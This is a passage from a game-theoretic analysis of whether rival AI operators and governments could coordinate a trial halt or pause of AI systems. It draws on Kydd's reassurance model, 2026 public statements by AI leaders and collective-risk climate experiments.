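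For two operators, the first round could be a short trial halt. Suppose the full halt would last a year and all payoffs are proportional to its length. A one-month trial divides every payoff by twelve, which leaves the critical belief at 44 percent, so the trial taken alone requires as much trust as the full halt. A trustworthy operator still has reason to risk it, because the other operator may turn out to be a partner for the rest of the year.

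Let t be the probability that each operator initially gives to the other's being trustworthy, and let α be the length of the trial as a share of the full halt. With the payoffs above, trustworthy operators take part and aggressive ones refuse if

1.05t/(0.65 − 0.4t) < α < 1.8t/(0.4 − 0.9t).

If the trial is too short, an aggressive operator loses so little by taking part that it will sometimes do so to exploit its rival later. If the trial is too long, a trustworthy operator is afraid to halt. The next table gives the lengths that work for a system nobody depends on and for one with a dependence cost (H) of 0.25 for the full year.

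| Trust at the start | Useful length if H is 0 | Useful length if H is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 to 3.0 months | 0.7 to 1.5 months |
| 10% | 2.1 to 7.0 months | 1.5 to 3.3 months |
| 20% | 4.4 months or more | 3.1 to 7.9 months |

The first column of lengths also applies to a pause in development with the same payoffs, because customers keep the existing systems. Reassurance can still work when people rely on a system, but the trial has to be shorter and its length chosen more carefully. If users lose their service during the trial, even a brief halt is a large loss for a bluffer, and a trustworthy operator is less able to bear a long one.

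Low trust makes the useful trial shorter. At 5 percent trust, an aggressive operator knows that its rival is probably aggressive too, so it has little chance of finding someone to exploit and a small cost is enough to deter it. Kydd can therefore claim that two peaceful states can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other. He disagrees with *offensive realists*, who hold that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

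Offensive realists object that conditions for a credible signal rarely occur, because a step that is safe enough for a peaceful state will usually be safe enough for an aggressive one. The table partly supports this objection. At 5 percent trust and a dependence cost of 0.25, the operators have to choose a trial lasting between about three and six and a half weeks. To find that range, they would need to know each other's payoffs quite accurately, but they need a trial because they lack that knowledge.

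Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with people in a laboratory. In their version, a peaceful player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and an aggressive player gets the reverse. Either type loses 1 when exploited, and both players get nothing if neither cooperates. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players recognized each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes.

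However, the effect was much smaller than in the theory. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and many peaceful pairs failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, whereas in Kydd's model peaceful players can compensate for it by choosing smaller first stakes. A single successful trial is therefore unlikely to settle the matter for two operators. If they could repeat it, each trial would add evidence, unless an aggressive operator was waiting for a longer halt to exploit.

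The trial would need inspectors, because an operator that kept using its system internally would avoid much of the loss that makes the signal believable. And because the operator could restart its system quickly, the rival learns about the operator's intentions but gets little protection if they change.

### What the public statements of 2026 revealed

By this standard, most of the prominent statements about slowing AI in 2026 were weak signals. At Davos in January, for example, Hassabis and Amodei supported a pause only if every competitor joined it. Such a statement commits a firm to nothing unless all its competitors act, and a firm can make it without expecting them to.

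The Davos statement in support of a pause by everyone shows only that the speaker prefers R, the result when both sides stop, to P, the result when neither does. This preference is found in an assurance game, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and harmony, so it rules out only deadlock. To tell an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma, a rival needs to know whether the firm prefers R to T, that is, whether it would still stop if it could secretly carry on alone. The statement doesn't show this, because a firm that wanted its competitors to stop so that it could overtake them would have said the same thing.

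Amodei's doubts about enforcement are what one would expect from someone who is willing to stop but thinks that his competitors would have to be forced. One would expect the same doubts whether he has misjudged them, as in a perceptual dilemma, or judged them correctly.

More than 1,100 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it launched. Signing may have been riskier for an employee than speaking at Davos was for a chief executive, although the risk to each person falls as more people sign. But employees do not decide what their firm does, so their signatures are better evidence of their own preferences than of the firm's. Employees could still change the firm's payoffs, because racing is less attractive to the firm if many of them would resign over a decision to continue. A competitor that knows this has some reason to trust the firm more.

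Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, came with Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The promise is closer to the kind of signal Kydd describes, because evaluators would hinder a firm that plans to race in secret more than one that doesn't. How much more depends on what they may publish and whether the firm can send them away. Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause seven months before, so a competitor had reason to ask what Anthropic would lose by dropping this one.

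Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis supported Amodei's call. Their agreement is encouraging if the obstacle is that each competitor thinks the others want to race. But praising an essay requires almost no sacrifice, and an aggressive firm would have good reason to do it too. A competitor that also let evaluators in would reveal much more about its intentions, because it would then find it harder to exploit the others' restraint.

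A sceptic can explain these calls without assuming that the firms fear disaster. If every firm slows down, the firms in front stay in front, and rules that are expensive to follow may keep new competitors out. A leader in the Leuven model gives up nothing by agreeing to a mutual pause, so its support is weak evidence that it would make a sacrifice. Support from a firm that was clearly behind would be stronger evidence, because a pause might keep it behind permanently.

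The sceptic's explanation fits these words better than it fits the laboratories' pauses that summer, which protected no one's market share. But the pauses are poor evidence of trustworthiness too, because the laboratories may have paused to avoid harm to themselves. A rival needs to know whether they would also stop to keep an agreement.

Firms also cannot speak for their governments, and President Trump refused to slow AI development. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes reassurance, in which states try to signal that their goals are compatible, from coercive bargaining. A refusal to slow down makes sense as a bargaining position in chicken, but it is self-defeating in an assurance game because it discourages Chinese leaders who would have halted alongside the United States. However, Trump could refuse as easily as he could agree, so those leaders can learn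 little from his refusal about what he would do after a serious accident.

The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI. Agreeing to talk reveals little about a state's intentions, because a state that planned to race would also want to hear what its rival is doing. Talks can still be useful, as in Baliga and Sjöström's example, where messages that bind neither side prevent most arms races if very aggressive states are rare. Talks can also prepare for a step that requires more sacrifice, such as a trial halt. Two governments could agree on how long the halt would last and how each would confirm that the other's system was off.

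If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet bent on racing, American leaders may have misjudged it, and the dialogue matters most if they have. But a state's restraint is convincing evidence that it does not want to race only if it could have raced. A government that lacks the chips for a race behaves much like one that does not want to take part, so an American official who already distrusts China can attribute its restraint to a lack of chips. A better test would be a step that China could easily avoid and that would hurt it only if it meant to race, such as admitting inspectors to its largest data centres. Chinese officials could reasonably ask the same of the United States.

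## Experiments with a shared catastrophic threshold

An AI disaster might depend on what five or ten operators do, and each may hope the others will do enough to prevent it. The closest evidence comes from climate change experiments in which groups of students lose their money unless they jointly give up enough of it.

### The collective-risk game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each player in a group of six €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account and then saw what the others had paid. Nobody got this money back. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever remained of their €40. If it held less, they lost that remainder with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

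If everyone pays €2 a round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps €20.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Kept on average if nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90 percent risk, if the other five players each pay €20, the sixth keeps €20 by paying the same. If she pays nothing, the group misses its target and she keeps €4 on average. But if the others pay nothing, she cannot reach €120 alone and would waste any money she paid. This is an assurance game with six players. At a 10 percent risk, a player who pays nothing keeps at least €36 on average, so paying €20 is never worthwhile. The players also do better when no one pays than when everyone does, which makes the game deadlock. At 50 percent, each player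 keeps €20 on average whether everyone pays or no one does.

The results follow this pattern, but half the groups failed at 90 percent, most of them narrowly, even though success was worth five times as much as giving up.

Because nobody can take a payment back, the incentive to continue grows as the game goes on. At a 50 percent risk, paying and refusing are equally good at the start. After each player has paid €2 in three rounds, each has €34 left. Finishing then leaves each player €20, while giving up leaves €17 on average. Even at a 10 percent risk, a group that reached the last round on schedule should finish, because finishing leaves each player €20, while giving up leaves €19.80 on average.

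### How many others have to join in

We can simplify the game so that each player pays either €20 or nothing. At a 90 percent risk, a player who pays keeps €20 if all the others pay and an average of €2 if any of them refuses. If she refuses, she keeps an average of €4. She should therefore pay if she thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that all the others will. That requires little trust in a single partner, but if she has five partners who decide independently, each must be at least 64 percent likely to pay. With nineteen partners, the figure rises to 89 percent.

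Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, model a case in which only some members of each group have to pay. Everyone either pays a fixed share of their money or nothing, and people tend to copy those who do better. A payment benefits the payer only if it is decisive, meaning that the group is exactly one payer short. Paying is therefore better when

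(chance of being decisive) × (risk) > (share of money paid).

In one example, a group of six needs at least three members to pay a tenth of their money each. If failure always brings disaster, paying is better as long as between 12 and 74 percent of the population pays. Below 12 percent, too few others pay for anyone to want to start, as in an assurance game. Above 74 percent, the others will probably do enough, so some people stop paying, as in chicken. If failure brings disaster half the time, the range shrinks to between 20 and 63 percent, and it disappears when the risk is below 29 percent.

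Santos and Pacheco conclude that people cooperate more when they perceive a high risk and when groups are small. They suggest that regional climate agreements may work better than world summits. This advice doesn't transfer well to AI, because each group in the model faces its own disaster, whereas two laboratories that halt together are still exposed to a third laboratory's system. The model still gives a reason to worry about how many operators have dangerous systems.

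### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The players first announced a target and a personal pledge, neither binding, and then contributed once.

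Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, within which every number was equally likely. For these groups, a computer picked the threshold after they had contributed. Ten groups played under each condition, with 500 students in all.

Suppose a group is about to contribute enough chips to reach the top of the threshold range, which would rule out disaster. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the chip's price minus the €0.05 it would have earned her. If the range is w chips wide, she raises the chance of disaster by 1/w, which costs her €15/w on average. She therefore gains by holding back when w is greater than 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

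| Threshold | Average payoff if the group makes itself safe | Expected loss from holding back one chip | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €32.50 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €32.25 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €32.00 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €31.75 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €30.00 | €0.15 | none | 18% |

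The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. In the last three rows, only one of the thirty groups had any chance, and it was 7 percent.

If nobody contributed, each player would get €16, so full cooperation paid about twice as much in every row. The rows differed in the effect of a single chip. When the range is narrow, holding back a chip costs a player more on average than it saves her, so the group is in an assurance game. A wide range puts the group in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding back a chip then saves her more on average than it costs.

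Barrett and Dannenberg found in an experiment published in 2012 that uncertainty about how much the players would lose has much less effect. If the threshold is known, a player who leaves the group one chip short is certain to cause the loss. It hardly matters to her whether that loss is €10 or €20, since either is far more than €0.95.

### Does a late warning help?

Real groups often decide repeatedly, and warnings may reach them partway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used the ten-round game again, with groups of six and $40 for each player. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. In one condition the threshold was $120. In the other three it could be anything from $0 to $240, and in two of these the players unexpectedly learned of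 a narrower range before round six. Each condition had ten groups.

| What the players knew | Total that would be best for the group | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $107 | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $132 | $124 | 61% |

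The second column suggests that cooperation did not collapse, despite the drop from 90 to 42 percent. With a range of $0 to $240, a group could guarantee its safety only by giving up all its money. A perfectly united group would have paid about $107 and accepted a 56 percent chance of disaster, and the real groups came close to that. Purely selfish players would have paid about $11 between them. In this experiment, uncertainty did most of its damage by making safety too expensive.

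Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed enough to make themselves safe, although this required just $22 from each player, $2 more than under the known threshold. The warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42 to 61 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The vaguer warning had no detectable effect.

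Hurlstone and colleagues regard these results as confirming the earlier ones, and the effect does go in the same direction. But an unknown threshold did less harm here than in the single-round game, where the widest range of possible thresholds left almost every group with no chance of avoiding catastrophe. They note that an earlier ten-round experiment, by Dannenberg and others in 2015, also found a drop from 100 to about 42 percent. Operators that can watch each other and adjust may therefore do better than the single-round results suggest.

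### Unequal players and promises

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the six-player game at a 50 percent risk with 240 students. A computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In some groups, every player paid €2 a round. In the others, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left them with €28 and €40 respectively. Every group therefore had €36 in its account when the players began choosing their own payments. In half the groups of each kind, players could twice make a non-binding announcement of how much they meant to pay.

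| | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Counting equal and unequal groups together, 13 of 20 succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, so Tavoni and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that communication raised success "dramatically". Chance would produce the gap between 5 and 2 about a third of the time.

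In the successful unequal groups, the rich players paid €3.17 on average in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in the failing groups. By the end, rich and poor in the successful groups had each paid about €20, while in the failing groups the rich had paid about €13 and the poor €18. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a group is closer to the target when its rich members pay more. But it also suggests that poorer players will not make up for rich ones who hold back. Rich and poor players also disagreed about what was fair, with 90 percent of the poor and 62 percent of the rich saying that the rich should pay more. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reports a later experiment in which the poor contributed disproportionately, so groups do not reliably settle on equal final payments.

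For AI, the rich player is probably the leader, which has gained most from running its systems. If operators behave like these students, a leader that offers early to bear more of the losses from a halt has a better chance of persuading the others. But a leader that halts first may lose its lead, while the rich players didn't risk losing their position to the poor ones by paying more.

### An uncertain danger point in a halt

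Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be, or how many such systems have to run, before a disaster becomes likely. The poker chip experiments suggest that this uncertainty would make operators less likely to cooperate, but whether it does depends on how much one operator's cheating adds to the danger.

The students could cheat by a single chip, whereas an operator that breaks a complete halt switches a whole system back on. In the first section's assurance game, this raises the risk of disaster from zero to 15 percent, which gives the operator an expected loss of 1.35 against a gain of 0.85. The 15 percent may be the probability that the system is past the danger point, in which case it already includes uncertainty about where that point is. The halt remains self-enforcing as long as that probability is high enough for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

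The same effect appears if each player in the poker-chip game must contribute either a full share or nothing. With a threshold between 140 and 160, a player who refuses saves €6.20 but raises the chance of disaster by 80 percentage points, which costs her €12 on average. Mutual contribution is then an equilibrium, although it wasn't when she could hold back one chip at a time. Cooperation now breaks down when the range of possible thresholds is about 36 chips wide, up from about 16, partly because a player who refuses also withholds the cheap chips, which add a lot of safety for very little money.

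The warning from these experiments therefore applies mainly to partial restraint. If operators agree to cap their computing power or restrict their systems to safe uses, each can exceed the limit by 1 percent and expect almost no extra danger. If all of them do that repeatedly, the limit no longer restrains them much. A complete halt requires operators to give up more but leaves less room for small violations, provided that they cannot secretly keep a few copies running.

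### No one can halt on another's behalf

In the game by Milinski and colleagues, a group can still reach the threshold when one member gives too little, because the others can pay €4 a round instead of €2. An operator that has already switched off all its AI can't make up for another that hasn't. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem, because the lowest contribution determines the result. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared the weakest-link rule in the laboratory with the usual rule, under which contributions add up. An uncertain threshold was particularly harmful under the weakest-link rule.

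This matters less with two operators, because each has only one other to worry about. With six it may decide the outcome, given the 64 percent figure above. The nearest equivalent to paying €4 would be to compensate a reluctant rival for halting. The rich players did something similar when they covered part of the poor players' share, but they didn't need the poor players' agreement. An operator would need its rival to accept the offer and then halt as promised.

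A halt is also reversible. A student who has paid €18 has only €2 left to pay, and can't get the €18 back by giving up. An operator that has kept its system off for nine months gains as much by restarting as it would have on the first day, and perhaps more if its rivals' systems are still off. Operators therefore lack the growing incentive to finish that helps groups in the later rounds. They could restore some of it with steps that are hard to undo, such as selling chips or dismantling data centres.

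Operators could also divide the halt into stages. In another ten-round experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, requiring groups to reach an intermediate target halfway through modestly improved their chance of reaching the final one. Operators might withdraw the riskiest uses first and check each other's compliance before going further, much as in the trial halts in Kydd's model. Until the last stage, though, restraint would be only partial, leaving opportunities for small violations.

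### The odds that operators believe

The groups' complete failure at a 10 percent risk does not show that a 10 percent risk from AI is too low for a halt, because the students had to give up half their money to be safe. If the target had required only €2 from each player, paying would have left €38, compared with €36 for refusing, and mutual payment would have been an equilibrium even at 10 percent. In the simplified game, mutual payment is an equilibrium when the risk is greater than the cost of safety as a share of what the disaster would destroy.

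This lesson applies to operators as well as students, and it implies that a halt takes a higher risk of disaster to sustain than a pause does. Suppose a pause would cost an operator 5 percent of everything it stands to lose in a disaster, and a halt would cost another 10 percent because it also switches off the systems its customers rely on. An 8 percent risk of disaster would be enough to sustain the pause, but the halt would need a risk above 15 percent.

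But operators have to estimate the risk, which the students knew exactly. If each operator has an independent 80 percent chance of judging the danger high enough to justify halting, two operators will both do so 64 percent of the time, and six will all do so only 26 percent of the time. Shared evidence would improve these odds. The warning that helped in the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues located the threshold to within 10 percent, whereas the published estimates from heads of AI companies range from "not zero" to 10 percent or more. A safety institute is unlikely to be able to give operators such a precise warning.

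The finding about the size of the loss applies only partly to AI operators. An operator that doesn't know whether a disaster would be five or thirteen times as bad as losing to its rival can act on the average of nine. But if two operators have different averages, a risk of disaster high enough for one to keep a mutual halt may be too low for the other, as in the first section.

### Prizes, stakes and enforcement

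The largest difference between these games and AI is that no player wins anything by getting ahead of the others, whereas an operator that keeps its AI running after its rival switches off may take the rival's customers or gain a military advantage. We can add such a prize to the simplified game and let a player who refuses to pay collect it if no disaster follows. At a 90 percent risk, the prize would have to exceed €160, four times the player's original money, to make refusing worthwhile. At a 60 percent risk, it would only have to exceed €10. Groups facing a high risk might therefore still succeed in a race, but at moderate risks even a small prize would make them fail. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han did include a prize, but its disasters struck only the winner.

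The sums were also small, and the students had received them from the experimenters minutes earlier. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Multiplying both the cost of safety and the loss from disaster by a thousand would not change the choice of someone who cares only about average outcomes, but it could change the choice of a firm that would go bankrupt during a long halt. Greater danger also doesn't necessarily make people more cooperative. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, found no effect of such a threat in online public goods games.

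The evidence on promises is easier to apply, because it depends more on incentives than on the amount of money. When the threshold was known, almost all players contributed as much as they had pledged, since breaking a pledge would probably have hurt them too. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, fewer than one in five kept their pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results by helping cooperative players persevere after their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders. A joint announcement by AI firms could similarly help those that already want to halt if the others do.

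For the remaining cases, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer by restricting trade with non-members. A comparable treaty on AI might deny advanced chips to any state that refused to halt. The penalty would not depend on where the danger point lies, so it could deter a state that doubted such a point existed.
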